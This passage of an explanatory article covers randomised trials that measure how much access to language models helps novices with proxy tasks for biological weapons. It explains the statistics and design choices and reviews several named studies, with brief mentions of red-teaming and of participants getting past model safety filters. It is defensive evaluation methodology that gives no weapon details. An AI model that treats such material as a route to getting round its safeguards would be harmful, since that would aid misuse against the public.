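# Measuring how much AI access helps people with dangerous tasks: randomised trials and what they estimate

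## What an uplift trial asks

An uplift trial measures how access to an AI model changes what people can do. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. The model arm works with a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), usually alongside the internet. The control arm has only the comparator, an alternative chosen by the researchers, which is usually the internet alone. Both groups attempt the same task, and the researchers compare how well they do.

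In trials relevant to AI safety, the task stands in for part of the work of building a weapon or causing mass harm, most often with biology. Participants answer questions, write plans or carry out harmless procedures that require similar skills, but they don't build a weapon.

AI developers have tied some of their safety commitments to the quantity these trials measure. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI has undertaken to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and that Anthropic and Google have made similar pledges. Assistance is counterfactual if it changes the result from what would have happened without it. A model can answer some dangerous questions, but people can also find answers to some of them in a university library. Developers and governments therefore need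 to know how many people, if any, would succeed with access to a model but fail without it.

### Two outcomes, one of them missing

A volunteer, Anna, is given a task that she will either complete, which scores 1, or fail, which scores 0. Statisticians call the result she would get with the model, Y(1), and the result she would get without it, Y(0), her potential outcomes. The effect of the model on Anna is the difference Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 if she would succeed only with the model, 0 if her result would be the same either way, and −1 if she would succeed only without the model.

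Anna can only be in one arm, so one of her two results never happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". His example was a ten-year-old's arithmetic course, where a child who has spent the year on a new syllabus cannot also have spent it on the old one. *Causal Inference* (2025), which compares three frameworks for the subject, treats this as a missing-data problem, because every person lacks at least one of the two results.

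Holland set out two conditions for measuring the model's effect by having Anna do the task twice, first without the model and then with it. Her result must not depend on when she makes the attempt, and the first attempt must not affect the second. A light switch meets both conditions well enough for flicking it on and off to be a fair test of what it does, but a person who has just spent five hours on a problem does not, because she has learned something or is tired or bored.

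The way out is to give up on Anna and ask about averages. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in the population of interest. Put differently, it is the mean outcome if everyone had the model minus the mean outcome if no one had it:

average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

Holland's argument depends on this simple arithmetic. Calculating the left-hand side requires both results from the same person, while the right-hand side requires only two separate averages, which can come from different people. One average can be estimated from a group that has the model and the other from a group that does not.

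This works only if the groups are alike in everything else that matters. If volunteers could choose their arm, those who picked the model might be better with computers, and might have done better at the task anyway. Comparing the two arms would then mix the effect of the model with the effect of those differences between people. Random assignment prevents this. If a coin toss decides who gets the model, skill and motivation have no influence on which arm a person lands in, so the average of Y(1) in the model arm is, apart from chance, the average of Y(1) among everyone in the trial. The same holds for Y(0) in the control arm. Athey and Imbens (2016) argue in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* that such experiments are especially valuable because the researcher controls who gets the treatment, which can eliminate selection bias.

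Random assignment still leaves room for chance, though. When the groups are small, it can easily put most of the talented people in one of them. Athey and Imbens describe an experiment on ten people, five with the treatment and five without. Even if those ten are the only people of interest, the average effect remains uncertain, because each person has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the experiment shows only one of them.

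The size of an effect is also defined only relative to another cause, as Holland insisted. The same chatbot could have a large effect compared with the internet and almost none compared with last year's chatbot.

Holland also warned that if the model helps some people a great deal and does nothing for others, the average effect may be irrelevant to a particular person, however carefully it is estimated. Athey and Imbens give the example of a company merger, where no randomised experiment will reveal how that particular firm would have fared had it not merged.

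The running example is an invented trial. Researchers recruit 200 people and randomly assign 100 to each of two arms. Everyone attempts the same task, and each attempt either succeeds or fails.

| | Succeeded | Failed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model arm | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Control arm | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The table has one potential outcome for each of the 200 people, and the other is missing. The usual summaries are the difference between the two success rates, called the risk difference, and their ratio, called the risk ratio.

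### Why testing the model alone is not enough

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and most safety testing uses other methods. The most common is the benchmark, in which testers give the model a fixed set of questions and score its responses against known answers. A benchmark measures what the model can answer, but it usually involves no human participants, so it can't estimate either average in the formula above.

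Some benchmarks include human scores. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) summarises a result in which one leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard practical questions about laboratory virology. This makes a large effect on novices more plausible, but it compares a model with experts. Uplift is the difference between how a novice performs with the model and how the same novice would perform without it, and the benchmark measures neither.

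People using a model may fail to reach an answer that the model can give when asked directly, as happened in a medical trial. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) used ten scenarios in which somebody falls ill at home. It randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to work out what might be wrong, either with one of three language models or with any method they would normally use. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group, most of whom used internet search or their own knowledge, did better than the people using models.

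The transcripts show where information was lost. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out some of the information needed. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, and users often failed to include the right suggestion in their final answer. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor simulations in which a second model played the patient predicted these failures. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may well be better at getting the necessary details from users. But the failures arose in the interaction between the model and the user, so a test without human users cannot detect them.

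The same problem appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (2025) collected answers to the same questions from models alone, people alone and people working with a model, in subjects that included mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. A model's accuracy when working alone did not predict the accuracy of the people using it. In biology, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. A benchmark score could also understate what people with access can achieve because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a benchmark typically gives a model one attempt at each question, whereas a determined user can consult several models for hours, troubleshoot and refine a plan.

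Red-teaming is the other common method. Testers pose as malicious users and try to get the model to produce something harmful. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, credit it with finding failure modes and "existence proofs" of dangerous capabilities. But the exercise normally ends once the model produces the harmful text. Vaccaro and colleagues object that this leaves open whether anyone could act on the text, and that reports of red-teaming rarely include a baseline showing what the same motivated people could have done with a search engine. Without that baseline, even a very alarming transcript doesn't establish that the model provided any uplift.

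Having outside experts grade a model's answers does not measure how much the model helps people either. Google, for instance, had specialists judge its Gemini models' answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In such an exercise the specialists only rate the answers, and nobody tests what they, or anyone less expert, could do with them.

### The first studies

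The earliest well-known study of people using chatbots for this purpose had no control arm. In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) reported a classroom exercise at MIT. Non-scientist students and instructors, in three groups of three or four, had one hour to find out how far chatbots would take them towards causing a pandemic. Soice and colleagues concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible even to people with little or no laboratory training, but described the exercise as qualitative and not a rigorous set of experiments.

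Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review of the early evidence, that the exercise had no baseline to show what the students could have learned from the internet. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, so some of what the groups found may not have come from the chatbots. The exercise showed that chatbots would discuss the subject with beginners, but it could not show that they provided any uplift.

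RAND, an American research institute, added the missing comparison. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, formed teams of three researchers who played malicious groups planning an attack. In the main comparison, four of these "red cells" had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models. Each cell had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per member. Expert judges then scored the plans for feasibility on a 9-point scale. Plans from cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that chance alone would often produce given the spread among cells (p = 0.64). No plan reached the scale's satisfactory range. Although labelled a red-team exercise, the study belongs with the trials because it had a control arm and random assignment.

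The trial was very small. It assigned whole cells, so it had only four results on one side and eight on the other, and one unusually good or bad team could move an average a long way. Three additional cells, outside the main comparison, showed how much teams could differ. Two, whose members had little experience of either biology or language models, produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. The third, whose members were skilled at getting round models' safeguards, produced the best, although fewer judges scored it, and its members seem to have succeeded by reading published papers diligently, not by using the model. Mouton and colleagues judged that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a model. That is a reasonable reading, and such large differences between teams are one reason why 12 cells could not have revealed a moderate effect in either direction.

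OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) followed within days. It tested individuals instead of teams and had a much larger sample: 50 biologists with doctorates and professional experience in a wet lab (a laboratory for hands-on biology or chemistry), and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked through five written research tasks, and graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 marked the answers. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

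The larger gain among experts is hard to interpret because they had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Their larger gain may have come as much from that version as from their training. OpenAI also acknowledged that with 100 participants the trial could detect only very large effects, and that finding information is not enough to make a weapon.

By early 2024 there had been one alarming exercise, which had no control arm, and two controlled trials, neither of which found a significant result. Peppin and colleagues concluded from this record that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. The trials don't support so strong a conclusion, because a non-significant result from so few people is compatible with either no effect or a sizeable one. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*,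 was more cautious and treated the RAND and OpenAI reports as guides for designing better studies, with too many limitations to be conclusive.

RAND tested models from the summer of 2023 and OpenAI tested GPT-4. Several generations of far more capable models have since replaced these, so the results are out of date. Later researchers used the same design with bigger samples and harder tasks and, in 2025, for physical work in a laboratory.

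### The trouble with the word "uplift"

The name of the whole enterprise is less settled than the method. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) complains that leading organisations use "uplift" in ways that contradict one another. Guidance from RAND applies it to any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute reserves "uplift studies" for work on how bad actors might use AI to do real harm. Anthropic has a similar focus on weapons but, according to the guidelines, gives no methodological definition. OpenAI, on their account, rarely uses the word, and then for differences between one model version and the next. (OpenAI's 2024 trial is an exception: it used "uplift" for changes in what people could do.)

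A developer might truthfully report that its new model gives little uplift over its previous model but much uplift over the internet. A reader who saw only the first figure could be falsely reassured.

Some methodologists also dislike the word "uplift" because it implies improvement, whereas, as the guidelines point out, a "treatment effect" can be negative, null or positive. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people experienced in running such studies, keeps "human uplift study" as the consensus label but calls it a misnomer, since not every study finds that access improves performance. The objection is fair, because RAND's point estimate was below zero, and in the medical trial people with chatbots were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition than people without them. The label is probably too entrenched to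 change, but it does little harm so long as "uplift" means the change that access to a model causes, compared with a stated alternative, and readers understand that this change can be zero or negative.

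## Setting up the comparison: participants, access and control group

The size of an effect depends on who takes part, what access they get, what the control arm has instead and how researchers score the result. These choices define the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes a template for stating a finding in one sentence, with blanks for the population and task, the form of AI access, the size of the effect, the human outcome, the comparator and the study period. A claim such as "The model doubled people's success" omits most of these details.

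Researchers define "novice" differently. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Gupta and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum level of education. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds, and some of their biology novices had experience testing language models.

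Skill with AI can matter as much as skill in biology. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. The guidelines therefore recommend that researchers measure both skills before assigning participants to arms, then randomise separately within each skill level to keep the arms balanced.

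### What the control arm has instead

The control group usually has access to the internet alone, an older model or a rival model that anyone can download. With the internet alone, the trial measures what having any model adds. With the developer's previous model, it measures what the new release adds to what customers already have. With a downloadable ("open-weight") rival, it measures what the new release adds to a model that can't be withdrawn, because its developer has published the trained model itself.

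In the invented trial from earlier, 12% of participants succeeded in the model arm and 4% in an internet-only control arm. Suppose the researchers had added two more arms of 100 people each, one with the developer's previous model and one with a competitor's downloadable model.

| Comparator | Success with the comparator | Success with the new model | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 4% | 12% | 8 points |
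| Developer's previous model | 9% | 12% | 3 points |
| Downloadable rival | 11% | 12% | 1 point |

All three differences are correct, and they are connected by simple arithmetic:

(new model − internet) = (new model − rival) + (rival − internet)

8 points = 1 point + 7 points

A trial that compares only the new model and the rival estimates the 1-point difference between them. It does not measure the rival's advantage over the internet alone. With a rival success rate of 11%, that advantage is at most 11 points, because success with the internet alone cannot fall below 0%. If both models had success rates of about 60%, it could be anything up to about 60 points. So a new model can perform almost the same as a rival and still help people far more than the internet alone does.

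The right comparator depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to publish a model can reasonably compare it with the downloadable rival, since withholding the new model would not remove the 7 points that people can already get. A government deciding how much to spend on defences needs to count all 8 points. Comparing each release only with a rival can also hide a gradual rise. If eight models in a row each add one point to the one before, no single comparison looks alarming, but the last model is eight points above the starting level. A practitioner in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem.

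### Beam against Kimi K3

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind. The company wanted to know whether publishing Beam, its first open-weight model, would add to the biological risk from models that people could already download, so it compared a pre-launch version with Kimi K3, a strong Chinese open-weight model. The trial had no internet-only arm.

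The 20 participants had at most an undergraduate education, and none had studied science or technology. Reflection excluded one further person, who did not finish. Ten participants worked with Beam and ten with Kimi K3, and Reflection hid the models' names behind aliases. Everyone had five hours to write a plan for a laboratory project relevant to biological weapons, using only their assigned model.

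Specialists at the consultancy Nemesys Insights and two outside experts had drawn up a rubric of 14 indicators, each marked pass or fail and weighted by importance. They left out several key indicators so that the rubric would not be a hazard. The indicators made up 80% of a plan's score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the stages in order.

Participants with Kimi K3 scored 6.6 on average, compared with 0.4 for those with Beam. But eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. The other nine averaged about 1.1.

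Reflection AI acknowledged that the difference was not statistically significant, that one person could move a group's average a long way, that the task covered only one pathogen, and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It took the result as evidence that its model was slightly safer than Kimi K3, and concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial, benchmark results and an outside assessment supported a rating of "Limited" for biological weapons. Under Reflection's framework, this rating means that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

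That rating fits the comparator, but a comparison between two models cannot support the broader claim that neither offers material uplift. If both groups had averaged 50 points, the difference would also have been zero. The low scores do lend the claim some support. An internet-only group could not have scored below zero, so the average uplift over the internet could not have exceeded the average score with the model. But ten people are very few for that argument. If one in five such users could write a good plan with Beam, a group of ten would still include none of them about 11% of the time. Participants also had no internet access alongside the model, so the trial doesn't show what they could have done with both.

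If the gap between the groups is real, its cause is also unclear. On a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, Beam scored 61% and Kimi K3 60%. On high-risk requests that a model should refuse, Beam refused 64.6% and Kimi K3 at most 35.9%. The gap may therefore reflect Beam's more frequent refusals rather than a difference in knowledge.

### Adding an arm with no people in it

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. Uplift is the difference in performance between people with the AI and people without it. There is synergy if people with the AI do better than both the AI alone and people without it. The AI-alone condition also shows whether the users contributed anything or just passed on the model's answers.

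Zhang and colleagues found that novices with only the internet scored 0.104 on average on a set of questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, while models alone scored 0.411 and novices with models scored 0.413. Access to models multiplied the novices' score by about four, but novices with models scored about the same as an average model alone. Novices made much less use of the models' abilities on a molecular biology test, scoring 0.253 with them while the best model alone scored 0.492.

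The pattern was reversed on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, where novices with models outscored the best model alone (0.278 to 0.211). Some of this advantage may have come from the web rather than from synergy between novices and models, because a few participants had found questions from the benchmark posted in full online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on the benchmark early.

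If a model can do a task that its users fail, that is a safety concern because better user training or a simpler interface could later increase uplift without any improvement in the model. The AI-alone arm can test whether a chatbot answers questions about cell culture correctly, but it can't test hands-on work such as handling the cells.

An extra arm can also separate help with starting a plan from help with improving one. Gupta and colleagues had one group write a plan without the model and revise it with the model the next day.

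### What counts as access

Safeguards are one of the largest differences between kinds of model access. Hong and colleagues gave participants models without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, so their estimate applies to someone who has got round the filters or never faced them. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, which is closer to what an ordinary customer gets. The safeguards may have made little difference in their study, because 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming them. A developer with stronger filters could see a large gap between estimates made with and without safeguards, and would need the first to assess the product as sold and the second to assess the danger if the filters fail.

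Hong and colleagues gave everyone a four-hour course in using language models before randomisation, so the difference between the arms reflects access alone rather than the combined effect of access and training. Participants' use still varied widely over the eight weeks, from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and 40% of the model arm never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, the one task with enough successes to test this.

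One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well people use AI for a task now, which a trial measures, with how well they will use the same model in a few years, after more practice. Safety decisions often depend on the latter. This is especially important for open-weight models like Beam, which remain available throughout that time.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers deliberately vary training and other things that could increase uplift: software tools, agents that carry out several steps by themselves, more computing power per answer, and fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised material. A trial of a plain chat window could miss most of what a model adds when it can search, run code and check its own work. For this reason, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

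Researchers disagree about how to present the model. The guidelines recommend identical interfaces in both arms, with the AI features disabled in the control version, so that the benefit of a better layout isn't attributed to the model. Vaccaro and colleagues want participants to use the interface that real users would have. The second approach seems better for a risk assessment, because an attacker gets the convenient interface together with the model and the harm depends on the combination. The first is more useful for finding out why a product helps.

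The available models may also change during a trial. Hong and colleagues began in late June 2025, added GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, and finished on 22 August. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 about halfway through data collection, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

How much a model change harms a trial depends on which participants get the new version. If everyone in the model arm gets it on the same day, the two arms remain comparable, but the estimand becomes the effect of a changing set of models over those particular weeks. If only some participants get it, the treatment varies between participants. Unannounced changes are worse still. A practitioner planning a cybersecurity study found that a model that had been able to run code and install tools had begun to refuse more requests. The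 model's name was the same, and the earlier version was no longer available.

### Being offered the model and using it

Participants who are randomly assigned to be offered a model may not use it. The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of the offer, which researchers estimate by comparing everyone assigned to the model arm with everyone assigned to the control arm, whatever they then did. The complier-average causal effect is the effect among people who would use the model if offered it and would not use it otherwise.

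In the invented trial, suppose that only 60 of the 100 people in the model arm used the model. Twelve of the 100 succeeded, against four of the 100 controls, so the intention-to-treat effect is still 8 points. If the offer did nothing for the 40 people who ignored it, the whole effect must come from the other 60:

8 points = 0.6 × (effect among users)

effect among users = 8 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 13.3 points

Counting people gives the same answer. Suppose that 11 of the 12 people who succeeded in the model arm used the model and one did not. Because of randomisation, the control arm should also contain about 60 people who would have used the model and 40 who would not, although nobody can tell them apart. Those 40 should have had about one success, like the 40 non-users in the model arm, which leaves three of the control arm's four successes for the other 60. So 11 out of 60 people succeeded with the model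 and 3 out of 60 comparable people succeeded without it, a difference of 8 in 60, or 13.3 percentage points.

Comparing users with non-users inside the model arm would be a mistake, because participants chose whether to use the model, and that choice brings back the bias that random assignment removes. The comparison gives 18.3% against 2.5%, a difference of nearly 16 points.

The division relies on several assumptions besides random assignment. The offer must have no effect on people who don't take it up, whether by encouraging them to work harder or by wasting their time on a login page. Nobody in the control arm may use the model, and participants must not affect one another, for example by sharing advice.

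"Use" also needs a sensible definition. The guidelines suggest, as an example, counting people as compliant if they used the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Under this rule, someone who used the model for half the tasks counts as a non-user but may still have benefited. If so, part of the measured effect comes from non-users, and dividing the whole effect by the share of users overstates how much the model helped those users.

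The guidelines make the intention-to-treat effect the main result and the complier effect a check on it. This is sensible for judging a trial because the intention-to-treat effect requires fewer assumptions. But a person determined to cause harm would presumably use any model that helped, so when many participants ignore the model, the intention-to-treat effect can understate the danger even if they otherwise resemble attackers.

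Hong and colleagues reported a different adjustment, which readers could easily mistake for the complier effect. They repeated their analysis on only the 128 participants, out of 153, who met the rules for taking part, chiefly by attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among all 153, 68.8% of the model arm and 55.3% of the control arm succeeded at cell culture, a difference of 13.5 points that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Among the 128, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference of 17.2 points was significant (p = 0.025).

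This "per-protocol" comparison excludes people based on what they did after randomisation. If weaker participants left one arm out of frustration and stronger ones left the other for summer jobs, the remaining groups would no longer be alike. The comparison excluded 13 people from the model arm and 12 from the control arm. The similar numbers are reassuring, but they don't guarantee that the people excluded from each arm were similar. The analysis of all 153 participants is therefore safer to quote.

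### When the control arm uses AI too

The control group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but people in an internet-only control arm can open a chatbot in another tab, and search engines may show them AI-written answers they didn't ask for. Researchers call this contamination. When the model helps, contamination usually raises the control arm's results and makes uplift look smaller than it is, which in a safety test is a more dangerous error than overestimating it.

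Suppose that 10 of the 100 controls in the invented trial used an equally good model anyway. The offer then raised use by 50 percentage points, from 10% to 60%, and the estimated effect among people whose use depended on the offer becomes 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 points. This calculation also assumes that nobody would use the model only because the researchers had forbidden it. The AI that controls use is rarely as good as the model being tested. If they used a weak free chatbot, counting it as equivalent makes the estimated effect too large.

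Preventing controls from using AI is better than correcting for it afterwards, and Hong and colleagues took several precautions. Participants worked on laptops supplied by the study, which blocked chatbots and the AI overviews on search pages. Controls could read discussion forums but not post in them, and they could not use email or messaging. The two arms worked in separate spaces. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 controls reported occasionally using AI to help with the study, and excluding them did not change any conclusions. People may be reluctant to admit breaking the rules, so four is probably a minimum.

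Zhang and colleagues relied more on trust. They told controls to use the "Web" tab in Google's search engine, which leaves out its AI Overview, and recorded all use of the models on their own platform. They could not rule out AI use elsewhere, but argued that most people doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good results. The argument is plausible, but the same lack of incentive may make participants in both arms try less hard than an attacker, who would care a great deal about the result.

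Trials with an "internet-only" control group also have to either block or allow the AI features in search engines. Most people no longer use search without those features. Blocking them gives a cleaner estimate of what AI adds in total, but the baseline is a situation that is disappearing. Allowing them gives an estimate of what a dedicated model adds to ordinary search today. Either estimate can be useful, but two trials with "internet-only" controls may have used quite different comparators.

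### What practitioners reported

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 people they had approached, all of whom had experience of running these studies. The interviewees discussed 16 studies in total, which ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Seven of the studies dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. The interviews yielded nine problems and some possible remedies. The guidelines draw on this work and add further material on each problem.

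| Problem | Remedies from the interviews | What the guidelines add |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some of the routes to harm | Shared task libraries, scores for sub-tasks | Choose one main outcome in advance, pilot the measures |
| No agreed control condition | Standard controls for common settings | Specify and justify the control |
| The people of interest are hard to recruit | Studies of staggered product launches | Define the population by expertise and AI skill |
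| AI skill varies and keeps growing | Training, or randomising within skill levels | Measure skill before randomising |
| Models change during the study | Fixed versions supplied by the developer | Pin the version, check whether changes mattered |
| Participants share advice, or controls use AI | Monitoring, amnesties, separation, restricted laptops | Log actual use, analyse everyone by assigned arm |
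| Participants know whether they have AI | Hiding the arms from assessors, careful later analysis | Use graders who don't know the arms |
| Secrecy hides the methods | Advisory boards, fuller reports for approved readers | Disclose which open-science steps took place |
| Readers apply results to other models and years | Clear reference points and documentation | State where the findings do not apply |

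The practitioners proposed an amnesty after the study, when participants could admit to using AI without penalty and researchers could then exclude their data. The guidelines instead keep everyone in the main analysis. This is the better approach, because control participants who manage to use a forbidden chatbot may also be the most resourceful people in their arm. If so, removing them would lower the control arm's success rate and exaggerate uplift. An amnesty is still useful for learning how much contamination occurred.

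Participants cannot be fully blinded to their arm when the control group uses the internet, because they can tell a search engine from a chatbot. People with the model may try harder because they expect it to help. Controls may lose motivation, which inflates the apparent effect, or work harder to prove a point, which shrinks it. Giving controls a rival model avoids much of this. Reflection could use aliases for the models in the Beam trial because both groups had a chatbot. However, this kind of comparison does not show how much the model helps beyond what the internet provides.

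Secrecy also obscures basic details of the studies. One practitioner complained that developers' published reports on their models often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or carried out a long planning exercise. Three of the 16 studies will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

The interviewees were unrepresentative of the field. Fourteen worked at American institutions and only one worked for an AI company, although Paskov and colleagues tried repeatedly to recruit more from industry. Having so few from industry is a particular weakness for the problem of models changing during a trial, because only the developers can guarantee that a version will stay fixed. Nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 guidelines produces better studies.

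## Outcomes scored on paper: question sets and written plans

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they score a safe substitute, called a proxy task. Random assignment makes the comparison between the arms fair, but only for the task people did. If the test leaves out the hard part, a model might double scores without raising anyone's chance of causing harm. The model might also help more than the test indicates, if people would mainly use it to fix problems that arise during physical work.

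Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking a proxy by how well it predicts performance on other tasks. Researchers would first rate every task on a set of features. Their example uses 18, covering the thinking a task demands, the fields of knowledge involved, the resources needed, and aspects of the risk, such as how easily others could detect the activity. A formula turns two tasks' ratings into a similarity score. The proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on tasks that closely resemble it (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25) before anyone uses it to draw conclusions about a dissimilar, dangerous task.

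The appendix to their proposal has a weaker test, a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target. Squaring 0.25 gives about 0.06, so a proxy could pass while explaining only 6% of the variation. The appendix also works through a case in which two tasks have a similarity of 0.78 and therefore an 88% chance of passing:

chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 × similarity))

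Vaccaro and colleagues chose 0.75 and 1.59 for illustration, and say that real values would have to come from data. With these values, even two tasks with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance of passing, so the 88% is not reassuring.

A harder problem is that checking a proxy against its target requires measuring uplift on the target, which researchers can do for harmless tasks that resemble the proxy but not for an attack. In the worked example, the proxy and the target have similar ratings for expertise and biological knowledge, and differ most in how detectable and reversible the activity is and how far its effects could spread. Any safe proxy will differ from a weapon in roughly those ways, so applying its results to a weapon always requires extrapolation. The checks would still help weed out bad proxies, because a written test that doesn't predict success at harmless laboratory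 work is unlikely to predict success at harmful work.

Developers sometimes drop a proxy because a higher score does not reliably mean a more dangerous model. Anthropic said in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with those models in September, that it intended to retire an automated DNA-design test. The test's scoring could reject designs that might work and pass others that would not.

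### Question sets

The cheapest proxy is a set of questions with known answers. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices problems from eight such sets. Some were multiple-choice questions about laboratory practice, and others were long coding and design tasks. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half per question to 13 hours for the longest task.

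The researchers assigned people in two ways. Ten participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film or psychology, worked through the written questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single long task.

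Alternation makes good use of a few people, because differences in ability largely cancel out. It also depends on one of Holland's conditions for testing the same person twice, that the first attempt must not affect the second. Someone who learned some virology from a chatbot on Monday could use it on an internet-only question on Tuesday, which would make uplift look smaller than it was. The number of people is a bigger limitation. The study's allocation of questions implies almost 400 attempts, but ten participants are a small sample of novices however many questions they answer.

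Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high, so "4.16 times more accurate" slightly overstates the effect. The figure of 4.16 and its interval are for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) in the two conditions. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. From the same starting point, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%, so the effect is large even at the lower end.

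Novices with models also did better than experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test they averaged 0.277, compared with 0.222 for experts and 0.051 for novices with only the internet. On questions about handling human pathogens they averaged 0.413 and the experts 0.310. In molecular biology the experts scored higher, averaging 0.325 to the novices' 0.253. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on these three sets. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues, so more time might well have raised their scores. The comparison is therefore good evidence that novices with models can answer questions that experts with less time get wrong, but weaker evidence that they have reached the experts' level.

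The models alone often outscored the novices using them, even though four-fifths of participants with models asked at some point for direct answers to key questions. Asking for answers is sensible on a multiple-choice test, but it makes the score depend partly on how often people accept the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more tended to do better.

Models gave no measurable advantage on only one of the eight sets, the 13-hour virology problem, which formed a set by itself. Controls averaged 0.582 and people with models 0.534, a difference well within chance. The researchers had given every participant the published paper on which the problem was based, and they suspect that participants therefore only had to read one paper instead of searching the literature. If they are right, this small design choice removed the part of the task where a model would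 have helped most, and the trial might have found a large effect if they had withheld the paper.

Question sets also differ in how closely they resemble an attacker's work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates the Virology Capabilities Test fairly highly because its questions target practical knowledge that people usually pick up in a laboratory. Epoch AI is more doubtful about LAB-Bench, another of the eight sets, because some of its questions ask the reader to find an error that the question-writers planted in a public protocol, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

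Even in a realistic test, someone has already noticed the problem, described it clearly and, if the test is multiple-choice, listed the possible answers. A novice working alone would have to do all of this and also judge which answers to trust. When participants with access to models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident controls. Access to models therefore improved people's judgement of their own answers but left them badly overconfident. A confident mistake loses one mark in an exam but can waste months in a project with many dependent steps.

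### Anthropic's trials of written plans

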